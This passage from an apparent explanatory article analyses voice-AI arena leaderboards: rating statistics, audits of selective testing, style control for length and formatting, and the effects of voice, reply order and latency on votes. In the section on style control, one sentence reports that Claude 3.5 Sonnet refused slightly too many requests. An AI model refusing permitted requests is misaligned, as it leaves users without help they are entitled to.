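An arena can narrow its intervals faster by choosing carefully which models to pair. The information in a battle is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one model wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a vote on the even match gives almost three times as much information. *MTalk-Bench* pairs models with similar ratings for this reason, and Scale's software more often selects pairs whose win rate is still uncertain.

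Uneven sampling does not distort the ratings if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because each result is judged against the opponent's strength. If the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly correct, a language model's rating also depends on which opponents it met most often. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair, to estimate the ratings that would result if all pairs met equally often. Scale's published formula weights every vote equally, so its ratings may depend more on the pairs that its users' habits make common.

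### Why ten votes from one person are not ten independent votes

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a study of computer-written text, notes that the Bradley–Terry model treats each battle as independent of all the others. People's votes are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will probably keep voting for the longer one.

In Talk Arena, the 500 votes on each pair of models came from only about 50 people. If each person always voted for the same model in a pair, those 500 votes would contain no more information than 50. When a person's votes are only partly correlated, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With *m* = 10 and a ρ of only 0.1, 500 votes are equivalent to about 263 independent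 ones, and the margin of error for two evenly matched models grows from ±4.4 to ±6 percentage points.

A bootstrap that draws single votes does not account for this. Drawing people instead, and keeping or dropping all of a person's votes together, would give accurate confidence intervals. The problem should be smaller in Voice Showdown if its users behave like those of Scale's text arena, where about 60% of participants took part in three or fewer battles. But a single user may still supply several battles from one long conversation in one noisy room.

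### Does one number per model fit the votes?

Voice Showdown condenses more into each rating than the other two arenas do. The fit replaces each combination of model and voice with the model alone, so that all of a model's voices contribute to one β. Suppose a model has two voices that appear equally often, and it wins 60% of its battles with one and 40% with the other against the same opponents. Its rating will be that of a model that wins half the time, which describes neither voice. Somebody who uses only the better voice has a better assistant than the rating suggests. (A fit can also include a separate term for each voice.)

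Scale's own figures allow a rough test of whether one rating per model is enough. GPT Realtime has a speech-to-speech rating of 962, and its successor, GPT Realtime 1.5, has 920. With a gap of 42 points, the older model should win about 56% of their battles. But Gosai and colleagues write that, compared with the older model, the newer one loses "roughly three out of four" direct battles. If this describes battles between the two, the gap should be about 190 points.

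An unusual rating scale can't explain the difference. Scale says it uses a "scaling factor of 400". On the standard scale, this factor applies to strengths expressed as powers of ten, which is why *RSI Arena* (2026), another arena that follows Chatbot Arena's method, includes a factor of ln 10 in its win formula. If Scale had left out the ln 10, 42 points would mean a win rate of only 53%. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* uses a scale on which 100 points equal one unit of β; on that scale, 42 points would mean 60%. Both rates are far below 75%. Adjusting for length and formatting doesn't explain the difference either, because the gap stays at 42 points.

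Ties could explain the difference only if they made up about three-quarters of the battles between the two models, which seems like a lot. The fit counts a tie as half a win, while the "three out of four" may leave ties out.

A small number of battles is a better explanation. If the older model's true win rate is 56%, it would win at least 15 of 20 battles about 7% of the time, but at least 75 of 100 only about once in 10,000 times. Scale doesn't report how many battles this pair had. Margins of around 12 points suggest that each of the two models had two or three thousand battles overall. If those were spread evenly, each model would have had several hundred against each of its five opponents. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if these two models rarely met.

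The fitted ratings must reproduce each model's total number of wins. If GPT Realtime 1.5 and the older GPT Realtime met as often as other pairs, the newer model would therefore have to win about 39% of its battles against the other four models, and the older one only about 35%. The newer model would then do better than its predecessor against the other four, even though it lost to its predecessor three to one.

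Patterns like this can arise when voters want different things. If three equally large groups of users rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit then rates all three models as equal. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single quality score can misrepresent users who favour different behaviour. Still, it is hard to see why two versions of the same product would produce such a cycle.

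The prompts may also differ from pair to pair. Every battle starts from a conversation with one of the two models, so battles between GPT Realtime and GPT Realtime 1.5 come only from people who were already using one of them. Gosai and colleagues found that GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English, and the older model about 10%. If those users spoke languages other than English more often than most users do, the newer model would lose to the older one unusually often.

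In the Speech Agent Arena, GPT-Realtime-1.5 was 56 points ahead of the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime, enough to win about 58% of battles. This is some evidence that the order of the two models depends on whether people are making assigned calls or chatting about their own affairs in more than 60 languages. It doesn't explain a mismatch within Voice Showdown, but it makes a different mix of prompts a more plausible cause.

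The "three out of four" may also simply come from another day's data, when the newer model had fewer votes, since several ratings in the text of Scale's report differ by a few points from those in its tables. Scale could settle the question by publishing the win rate and number of battles for every pair. Li and colleagues printed head-to-head win rates next to their ratings, so readers can see where the two disagree.

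### What audits of text arenas found

A developer may have chosen its published rating from several, which the discussion so far has not taken into account. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena whose authors include staff of the AI developer Cohere, found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish their best result and withhold the rest. Even if all the variants were equally good, chance would give one of them a higher rating than the others.

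The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replies that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can discard an unlucky result benefits from this noise. Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. The audit's simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, and Arena says these figures reflect an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its own estimate is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive after release.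 Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Picking the best of several results gains more when ratings are noisier, and voice arenas have noisier ratings because they have fewer votes. With intervals of ±27 points, as in the Speech Agent Arena, the best of ten identical entries would on average score about 21 points too high. That would have been enough to lift the ninth-placed model in the September table to sixth. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this in a voice arena. Under Scale's rules for Showdown, only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard, each score stays up for at least 30 days, and removal requires 30 days' notice. These rules stop a developer from quickly withdrawing a bad published score, but they don't rule out private tests beforehand.

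Removing models can also distort the ranking of the rest. The same audit found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models. In its simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the questions gradually shifted from one kind to the other. Withdrawing one model halfway changed the final order, because its old results came from questions that people no longer asked. Voice arenas will face the same problem as they replace old models and their users find new things to ask.

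Another way to audit a ranking is to find how few votes must be removed to change which model comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to swap first and second place. In both of those votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked below 40th, which lowers a rating more than a loss to a close rival does. Changing the top model took 28 deletions out of 29,845 votes in an arena for questions about images. The most robust set was MT-bench, which used expert voters and 80 carefully written questions and required 92 deletions out of 3,355.

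This sounds worse than it is, because the deletions are the most damaging ones possible. A follow-up, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), found that changing votes at random barely affected the order. Moving the lower model clearly ahead, so that the intervals no longer overlapped, took 13 times as many changes on average as just reversing the order. A pair that two votes can reverse is usually nearly tied. Voice Showdown has such a pair at the top of its speech-to-speech table, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio (1060) leads GPT-4o Audio (1059). A few changed votes would probably reverse them, but Scale already ranks both first.

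Intervals don't fully remove the problem, however. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one model was the only leader even after allowing for uncertainty, yet deleting a small fraction of the votes ended its sole lead. A bootstrap measures how results change when votes vary at random, so it doesn't show when a result depends on a few odd votes.

Neither team tested a voice arena, and there seems to be no published audit of one for either selective testing or sensitivity to a few votes. Outsiders can't easily check Voice Showdown's sensitivity to a few votes because Scale keeps the votes private. Scale could run that check itself, and Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a laptop to run it on about 50,000 votes.

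## Do voters reward the style of an answer over its content?

Talk Arena's ranking surprised the researchers who ran it. Voters ranked the cascade of Whisper and Llama 3 8B, a small language model that anyone can download, first. DiVA, an end-to-end model, came second, followed by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio and Typhoon. Li and colleagues had also tested these systems on static benchmarks for 14 tasks, from transcription to recognising sarcasm. At least one end-to-end model beat the cascade on every task, and GPT-4o had the best score on six. Typhoon was the best at following spoken instructions but came last in the votes.

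Developers have long since replaced all six systems, so the ranking is no help in choosing an assistant today, but it does show how far votes can differ from benchmark scores. They differed partly because the words alone were enough to answer most of the questions people asked. Another reason may be the systems' writing style, since Talk Arena's voters read every answer. The top two systems, the cascade and DiVA, both write like text chatbots. The cascade's replies came from an ordinary chat model, and DiVA's developers had trained it to imitate a text model.

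### What reasons did voters give?

Li and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the voters' explanations, leaving out ties, and sorted them by hand. Of these, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness, 12% whether the answer was in the right language, 11% accuracy and 11% how human the model seemed. Because the sample is small, the figure for detail has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

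The researchers conclude that three of these five reasons concern style, presumably detail, language and human-likeness, which add up to 54%. That seems too high. One voter preferred a model because it "answered me more in-depth", and an answer with more relevant facts has more content. Replying in Thai to an English question, as Typhoon occasionally did, is a failure to answer, even if the Thai is good. Only human-likeness is clearly a matter of style, and voters disagreed about it. One liked an AI that admitted it can't have opinions, while another liked a model for being friendly and inquisitive. Style accounts for between 11% and 54% of the explanations, depending on what counts as style.

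Voters may care about accuracy even though the figure for it is low. Often both answers are right, or the voter can't tell which is wrong. A person who asks what a galaxy is, for example, probably doesn't already know. The explanations also capture only the influences that voters notice. Someone might choose an answer because its bold headings make it look thorough, and then write that it was more detailed. To detect this, researchers have to compare the votes with features of the answers that a program can count.

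### How style control works

The method comes from text arenas. In summer 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini placed near the top of Chatbot Arena, where few people expected it. The newsletter Interconnects went through its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported in *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) then introduced style control, which adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

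P(1 beats 2) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ·(φ₁ − φ₂)).

The strengths β and the function σ are the same as before. The lists φ₁ and φ₂ contain the same measurements for the first and second answers, such as length and number of headings, and γ contains a weight for each measurement. The dot product multiplies each difference between the two lists by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting the model estimates the strengths and weights together. If all the weights are zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

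Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between their strengths. If A's answers contain one more unit of formatting than B's, and formatting has a weight of 0.31, then formatting accounts for 0.31 of that gap, leaving about 0.10. With equal formatting, A would win only about 52% of battles, and its lead would shrink from 70 rating points to 17.

The program can only estimate that weight if the models' formatting varies from answer to answer. If A's answers always had one unit more than B's, the program could not separate the effect of A's strength from the effect of its formatting. The estimate therefore depends on battles where a model formats an answer differently than usual. If A wins less often when its answers are plainly formatted, the weight for formatting goes up.

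The method can also go wrong here, especially with speech. A system that has misheard its user may reply with a short, plain "Could you repeat that?" and lose. The fit then treats the loss as evidence that people dislike short, plain answers, even though the system lost because it misheard.

LMSYS measured length in tokens and counted headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists. Adjusting for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from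 16th to 10th.

The estimated effect of formatting depends on which other features the fit includes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed text arena with 116 models. With only formatting in the fit, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When the researchers added length and several measures of language, this fell to 11%, and lists no longer had a detectable effect. In this larger fit, length raised the odds by 8%, and the largest positive effect, 17%, came from a varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words.

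Varied vocabulary may not be a matter of style, since an answer that keeps repeating itself may contain less content. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding features to the adjustment. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

### Length and formatting in Voice Showdown

Scale's voice arena uses the same formula, with the differences in length and markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Gosai and colleagues report a formatting weight of 0.31 in Dictate and 0.07 in speech-to-speech. They don't specify the unit, but if it is one standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more formatting than an otherwise evenly matched opponent would win 58% of the time in Dictate and 52% in speech-to-speech.

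Formatting affects votes even on spoken answers, which Scale attributes to voters still looking at the transcript next to each reply. Users also preferred longer answers in both modes, but Gosai and colleagues don't publish a weight for length. For comparison, Scale AI reports that in its text arena, an answer 2,000 tokens (well over a thousand words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The rest were ties and losses.

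The table gives Voice Showdown's ratings from March 2026 before and after the adjustment for length and formatting. Scale calculated the shifts with the anchor model, Qwen 3 Omni, fixed at 1000. The last column recalculates the shifts from the same figures with the average of all models in that mode fixed instead.

| Mode | Model | Rating | Adjusted rating | Shift with Qwen fixed | Shift with the average fixed |
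|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | Gemini 3 Pro | 1073 | 1044 | −29 | −42 |
| Dictate | Gemini 3 Flash | 1068 | 1043 | −25 | −38 |
| Dictate | GPT-4o Audio | 1019 | 1015 | −4 | −17 |
| Dictate | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | −13 |
| Dictate | Voxtral Small | 925 | 941 | +16 | +3 |
| Dictate | Gemma3n | 918 | 943 | +25 | +12 |
| Dictate | GPT Realtime | 875 | 926 | +51 | +38 |
| Dictate | Phi-4 Multimodal | 729 | 797 | +68 | +55 |
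| Speech-to-speech | Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 | +15 | −24 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 | +43 | +4 |
| Speech-to-speech | Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 | +69 | +30 |
| Speech-to-speech | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | −39 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 | +53 | +14 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 | +53 | +14 |

In Dictate, the adjustment shrinks the gap between first and last place from 344 points to 247, and only Voxtral Small and Gemma3n swap places, with two points between them. So even where people read the answers, length and formatting explain only a little over a quarter of the gap. Voters were mostly responding to something else, though some of that could be style that Scale didn't measure, such as tone.

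The order changes more in speech-to-speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio drops from first to third, and GPT Realtime overtakes Qwen. Gosai and colleagues attribute these shifts to answer length, since formatting has little weight in this mode. Grok Voice gains the most, almost entirely because its answers are short.

All five of Qwen's rivals gain in speech-to-speech because Scale holds Qwen's rating fixed. The adjustment only compares models with one another, so if Qwen gives long answers and the adjustment lowers it relative to the other models, that drop appears as a gain for all of them. If Scale had anchored the ratings to a model with short answers, most of the same shifts would appear as losses. With the average fixed instead, as Zilinskas and colleagues do, Grok's gain falls from 69 points to 30, Gemini's gain of 15 becomes a loss of 24, and Qwen loses 39, more than any other model in that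 mode.

GPT-4o Audio hardly moves in Dictate, which means only that length and formatting helped or hurt it about as much as they did Qwen. Gosai and colleagues take the small shift as evidence that its ranking is "almost entirely content-driven", but the shift would also be small if both models had gained a similar number of votes by writing at length.

### Writing for listeners

Li and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o did badly in Talk Arena because OpenAI had tuned it for speaking. Research on how people want spoken answers worded makes this plausible. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 questions. Some people read the answers and others heard a synthesiser speak them, and each person scored the answers from 0 to 2 on six qualities. Readers and listeners gave almost the same scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness.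 Listeners gave lower scores than readers for length (1.44 compared with 1.70) and for the amount of information (1.59 compared with 1.72). People who marked an answer down on these two qualities nearly always did so because it was too long or contained too much information.

Listeners can't skim a long answer or go back to a sentence as readers can. Cho and colleagues collected radio journalists' rules for writing text that will be heard and turned them into an instruction for language models. The rules include giving each idea its own sentence, putting the subject first, limiting names and numbers, and avoiding hyphenated adjectives. The instruction also tells the model to leave out lists and, if an answer has many steps, to give the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more. With the instruction, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 182 words to 37, and listeners preferred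 the new version or called it a tie 88% of the time.

Brevity was only part of the explanation. Falcon, a smaller model, already gave short answers, and its best version wrote slightly longer ones than the original, but in simpler language.

Developers now build these preferences into training. *UltraVoice* (2025), a set of training conversations for spoken models, specifies answers without parentheses or numbered lists that take 15 to 30 seconds to speak, or about 40 to 80 words at 160 words a minute. In Talk Arena or Dictate, such an answer might appear beside several formatted paragraphs from a text model. A reader who wants detail could vote for the longer answer, even if the short one would be exactly right for someone cooking dinner.

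In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Japanese model on pairs of answers, one suitable for speech and one in written style. An AI judge then scored the model on two versions of the same small test, one for written answers and one for spoken answers. The score fell from 3.97 out of 5 to 3.78 on the written version, but rose from 2.91 to 3.44 on the spoken version once the researchers also instructed the model to speak conversationally. With that instruction, the average answer shrank from 326 words to 78.

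The judge's rules partly guarantee the second result, because an accurate answer in written style can score at most 3. The drop on the written version probably understates the conflict, because the researchers measured it with training alone, without the conversational instruction, and those answers still averaged 302 words. The researchers didn't report how the 78-word answers would do on the written test.

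In the Voice Showdown arena, GPT Realtime, which OpenAI built for live conversation, trails Qwen by 125 points in Dictate. Adjusting for length and formatting narrows the gap to 74 points, mostly because GPT Realtime uses so little markdown. Its plain style may therefore explain roughly two-fifths of the original gap, but something else must explain the rest.

Listeners as well as readers can favour longer answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of answers to 100 prompts. Some read the answers and others heard the same words from a speech synthesiser. Both groups rated longer answers higher, though the effect was about 40% stronger among readers. This fits Scale's finding that voters favour length even in speech-to-speech. Cho's result is compatible with these findings because the listeners were asked directly about length, and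 people can find an answer too long and still think it the better of two.

The preference for length may also be weaker in real conversations than in this experiment. Most of Broukhim and colleagues' listeners read the earlier part of the conversation and heard only the two answers. Length had almost no effect on the ratings in two smaller follow-up groups that also heard the earlier part.

Readers and listeners agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is about chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each answer had only about nine ratings per group, and agreement was higher among clear preferences. But the difference between reading and hearing also varied across prompts by more than chance would explain. When giving reasons, readers more often mentioned "detail" and listeners "help". A leaderboard based on reading is therefore a poor guide to which answers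 people want to hear, even when the words are identical.

### Does style control remove quality as well?

The main objection to style control is that length and formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a longer answer may cover a risk that a shorter one omits. LMSYS itself gave the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. Style control can't distinguish useful length from padding because it estimates one average weight for length and applies it to every answer. A model that writes more because its answers contain more useful information therefore loses points along with one that repeats itself.

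If style control removed mostly bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with independent tests of ability than unadjusted ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with outside benchmarks, and the results did not show that the adjusted rankings measure ability better. This counts against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, though it doesn't prove that the adjustment is wrong, since benchmarks miss much of what people value.

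The weights are also hard to interpret. Users of Scale's text arena tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, or that something it didn't measure explains the pattern. The weights for length and bold text could likewise reflect something other than a preference for those features.

Defenders of style control can reply that a model's formatting is easier to change than its knowledge. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text to Scale's text arena because of how its API worked, and adjusting for markdown raised it from ninth place to fifth. A developer who uses o3 in an app can ask for headings and lists in one line of instructions. The adjusted ranking is more informative for that developer because it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same form. Without adjustment, companies could also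 climb the ranking by making their models wordier.

This is a good argument for publishing an adjusted ranking, but not for replacing the original. The unadjusted ranking estimates which model people would choose with its default length and formatting, and the adjusted one shows how much that choice depends on them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, and Scale already lets readers switch between them. The argument is weaker for length than for markdown. A user can ask a model for 300 words instead of 60, but a model with little information about the subject will pad the answer.

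### Same content, different form

An experiment could settle part of the dispute by changing the form of an answer while keeping its content, which is easy to do with Markdown. In some Dictate battles where both replies contain formatting, Scale could remove it from one reply, chosen at random, without changing a word. If formatting had no effect on votes, the reply that kept it would win half the time. If it won 58%, as a weight of 0.31 suggests, about 320 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Mishearing couldn't explain such a result, because Scale would choose which reply to change at random.

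Length is harder to test, because most ways of lengthening an answer also change its content. Researchers would need at least three versions of each answer: the original, one padded with repetition and pleasantries, and one lengthened by the same amount with more correct, relevant facts. If voters prefer the padded version to the original, they are rewarding length itself. If they prefer only the version with more facts, the weight for length mostly reflects content, and style control has been removing real differences in quality from the ranking. Researchers could also have a synthesiser read the three versions aloud, to test whether listeners tolerate padding less than readers do.

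Broukhim and colleagues come closest to this design, but they varied whether people read or heard the words, not the style of the answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and markdown. Arena later extended style control to cover how positive an answer sounds, but it still used ordinary votes and warned that positive answers might also be better.

Even a randomised trial would show only that formatting wins votes. To find out whether formatting makes an answer better, researchers would also have to test how well people can use the answer. For example, they could show participants formatted and unformatted answers to a first-aid question and measure how quickly and accurately they find the next step in each. If formatting helps, voters who prefer it are choosing the better answer, and an arena should not correct its rankings for that preference.

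## How much of a vote goes to the voice and its timing?

A spoken answer comes with a voice, a pace and a delay, and people may be voting on any of these as well as on the words. Arena votes alone can't show how much each matters, because rival systems usually give different answers too. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, avoided this problem by having different systems speak the same words.

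### The same reply from two agents

The researchers began with recordings of trained actors improvising service calls, one playing the customer and the other the company's representative. They chose 120 of the representatives' turns, each 8 to 30 words long, from calls to airlines, banks, restaurants and other businesses. Speech synthesisers from Cartesia, Deepgram, ElevenLabs, Google, OpenAI and Rime spoke every turn from its transcript. The researchers used eight voices from each company, half of them female, and gave all the clips the narrow sound of a telephone line.

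On each trial, a listener heard the customer's line and then two agents giving the same reply. One group answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and a separate group answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" In the first experiment, both agents were synthetic, and 455 listeners made 13,649 judgements. In the second, one agent was the original actor, and 199 new listeners made 5,868 judgements.

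The systems ranked differently on the two questions. Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system at sounding human, but only a 49% chance of being the one people wanted to talk to. Deepgram's chances were also lower on the second question (40%, compared with 55% on the first), while Google's were higher (49%, compared with 33%). Cartesia came first for preference and almost tied with Rime at the top for sounding human. OpenAI's synthesiser came last on both.

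Listeners picked the synthetic voice over the actor as the more human one in 19% of trials, but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They wanted to talk to Cartesia's voices about as often as to the actors (49%), although no system came close to the actors at sounding human. Girard and colleagues point out that a bored or curt representative may sound perfectly human without being the one customers would choose.

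An arena vote is much closer to asking people which agent they would rather talk to, so a test of how human a voice sounds is a poor substitute for it. Automatic scores did no better. Three programs that predict how natural a recording will sound to listeners all rated the actors below every synthesiser, and none reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to.

The experiment tested only speech synthesis. The listeners overheard one short reply and did not use the agent to complete a task. The replies were an actor's words, and a language model might have written something longer or stiffer. The results show that voice can decide a vote when the words are the same, but not how often it outweighs a better answer.

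### Separating a voice from its system

Voices from the same system also differed a great deal. To measure this, Girard and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, the probability that a listener chooses the first clip is

P(first clip chosen) = σ(α₀ + αₗ + η₁ − η₂).

Here α₀ is listeners' average tendency to favour whichever clip plays first, and αₗ is how far this listener departs from that average. The strength η of each clip is a sum of four parts:

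η = β + *u* + *w* + *g*.

The system's strength is β. *u* is how much better or worse this voice is than the system's average, *w* is the same measure for this clip, and *g* is this listener's personal liking for the system. All of these terms except α₀ and β are "random effects". For example, the fit treats the 48 voices' *u* values as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width, instead of estimating each voice separately.

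The choice of voice may matter almost as much as the choice of system. For preference, the spread among one system's voices was 0.73 times the spread among the six systems (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). For sounding human, the ratio was 0.82.

A test that uses one voice per system can't show whether listeners liked the system or just that voice. Suppose a tester picks one voice from each system at random. If both spreads follow a bell curve, a ratio of 0.73 means that the tester would put two systems in the wrong order about 20% of the time, even with unlimited votes. With eight voices per system, this falls to about 8%.

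The problem is also worse for some systems than others. Google's eight voices sounded about equally human, so testing one would have been enough to measure this. Deepgram's voices varied so much that one a standard deviation above the Deepgram average would beat an average one about 70% of the time.

That matters for the Speech Agent Arena, which includes Deepgram's cascade. According to Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, each cascade runs with the vendor's default settings or a configuration the vendor requested. If this means one voice per cascade, a vendor could gain or lose many places through its choice of default voice. The rating would still fairly reflect the product as most customers first use it, but the arena wouldn't have tested the product with any other voice a customer might choose.

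### How Voice Showdown handles voices

Scale's arena is better on this point. If all 52 of its combinations of model and voice belong to the six speech-to-speech models, each model has almost nine voices on average, so which voices happen to be used should have a fairly small effect on its results.

The choice of voice still makes a large difference within a model. In Scale's launch post, Gosai and colleagues report that one model, which they don't name, wins 30 percentage points more often with its best voice than with its worst. If the two voices won 65% and 35% of their battles against the same opponents, they would be about 215 rating points apart. First and last place in the speech-to-speech table are only 140 points apart.

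Some of that swing must be luck, since the best and worst of several voices will score differently even if all are equally good. With eight equal voices and 300 battles each, the best and worst would differ by about eight percentage points on average. Scale doesn't say how many battles each voice had, but 300 is a reasonable guess from the width of its confidence intervals, so most of the 30 points are probably real. The 30-point swing is also for only one model, presumably the most extreme, and other models' voices may differ as little as Google's did in the controlled experiment.

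Gosai and colleagues also found that when the most successful voices lose, it is usually because the model misheard or gave an incomplete answer, and seldom because of how they sound. They conclude that once a voice sounds good enough, understanding and content decide the battle. This is plausible, but some of this pattern would be expected anyway, because a voice that few people dislike will rarely lose because of its sound, so most of its losses must have other causes.

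Gosai and colleagues try to keep the gender of the voice from affecting the vote. Their software classifies every voice as masculine or feminine and only pairs voices from the same group. Otherwise, if users preferred feminine voices, a model would win more often when it happened to get a feminine voice and its opponent a masculine one. But the rule also prevents Scale from learning whether users have such a preference. Girard and colleagues' study doesn't show this either, because they also mostly matched voices by sex.

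Voices matched by gender can still differ in pitch, accent and apparent age. Someone who has chosen a female voice may also hear two male ones in a battle, because the two replies only have to match each other.

### Which reply plays first

When replies are spoken, one has to play first, which can help or hurt it. In Scale's app, reply A always plays first. Gosai and colleagues added a term for this order effect to their fit and got a coefficient of 0.05 in favour of A, which means that two equally good replies would split the votes about 51% to 49%. In Dictate, where users see both replies together, the coefficient was −0.01.

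Playing first gives a model a small advantage, worth about nine rating points if it always played first, and Scale's standard ranking already subtracts it. The advantage may arise because users need to hear only three seconds of each reply before voting, and some probably listen to the first reply in full and cut the second short.

The order of the calls could matter more in the Speech Agent Arena, where participants must remember one call lasting several minutes while they make another. Artificial Analysis describes no adjustment for order. If it assigns the order at random, the effect should roughly cancel out over hundreds of battles, but it would still add noise.

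### Faster speech and fewer pauses

Girard and colleagues measured seven features of each clip's delivery. Listeners tended to choose the clip with more syllables per second, and the one with fewer pauses between clauses, both when asked which clip they preferred and when asked which sounded more human. They also tended to prefer clips with more variation in pitch and clips with a more clearly falling pitch on the last word. Variation in pitch was the only feature that clearly mattered more for preference than for sounding human.

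The researchers did not speed up any clips, so the faster voices may have been better in some other way. The listeners may also have been impatient, since they received a fixed payment for a session of up to 30 comparisons. Someone writing down a booking reference over the phone might well prefer a slower voice.

Neither Scale nor Artificial Analysis describes adjusting for pace, so any votes lost because of a slow voice count against the model, even in Scale's style-controlled ranking. This seems right, because the pace is part of what the user hears. But the same reasoning applies to the silence before the reply, which Scale removes.

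### How long people wait

The gap between speakers in human conversation is typically about 200 milliseconds. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, cites this figure and research suggesting that delays under about a second feel fluid. The usual measure for voice assistants is time to first audio, the delay before a spoken reply begins. Each stage of a cascade adds to this delay. *HEART* allows 150 to 300 milliseconds to detect the end of the user's speech and transcribe it, about 500 for the language model to start its reply, and 100 to 200 for the synthesiser. The total is about 750 to 1,000 milliseconds.

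Some of this delay serves a purpose, because a system that replies the instant a user falls silent will often interrupt someone who was only pausing to think.

Voice Showdown removes delay from the comparison by waiting until both models have begun to produce a reply and then releasing the two together. If one model takes 0.8 seconds and the other takes three, the user waits three seconds and can't tell which was slow. Even without this rule, Scale could hardly compare delays in its speech-to-speech mode, because the second model has time to catch up while the first reply is playing.

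Participants in the Speech Agent Arena hold a live call with each system, so they experience its response delay. When the arena launched in August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that systems with a shorter time to first audio generally had higher ratings. The leader, the "Minimal" setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, took 0.96 seconds and was rated 1046. GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.14 seconds and was rated 914, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54 seconds and came last with a rating of 699.

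The pattern was much weaker by December, when Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* included newer systems and recalculated arena results.

| System | Time to first audio | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 0.96 s | 1078 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 2.99 s | 1063 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 1062 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 0.39 s | 949 |
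| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 1.54 s | 844 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 0.79 s | 816 |

The last-placed system replied faster than the leader, and the fastest system ranked in the middle. Across the 25 systems with figures for both delay and rating, the correlation between the two is only −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Without the unusually slow High setting of Gemini 3.1, the correlation strengthens to −0.42, but it disappears if three slow Qwen systems are also left out. Those three may have lost because they were slow, or for some other reason that Qwen's models share.

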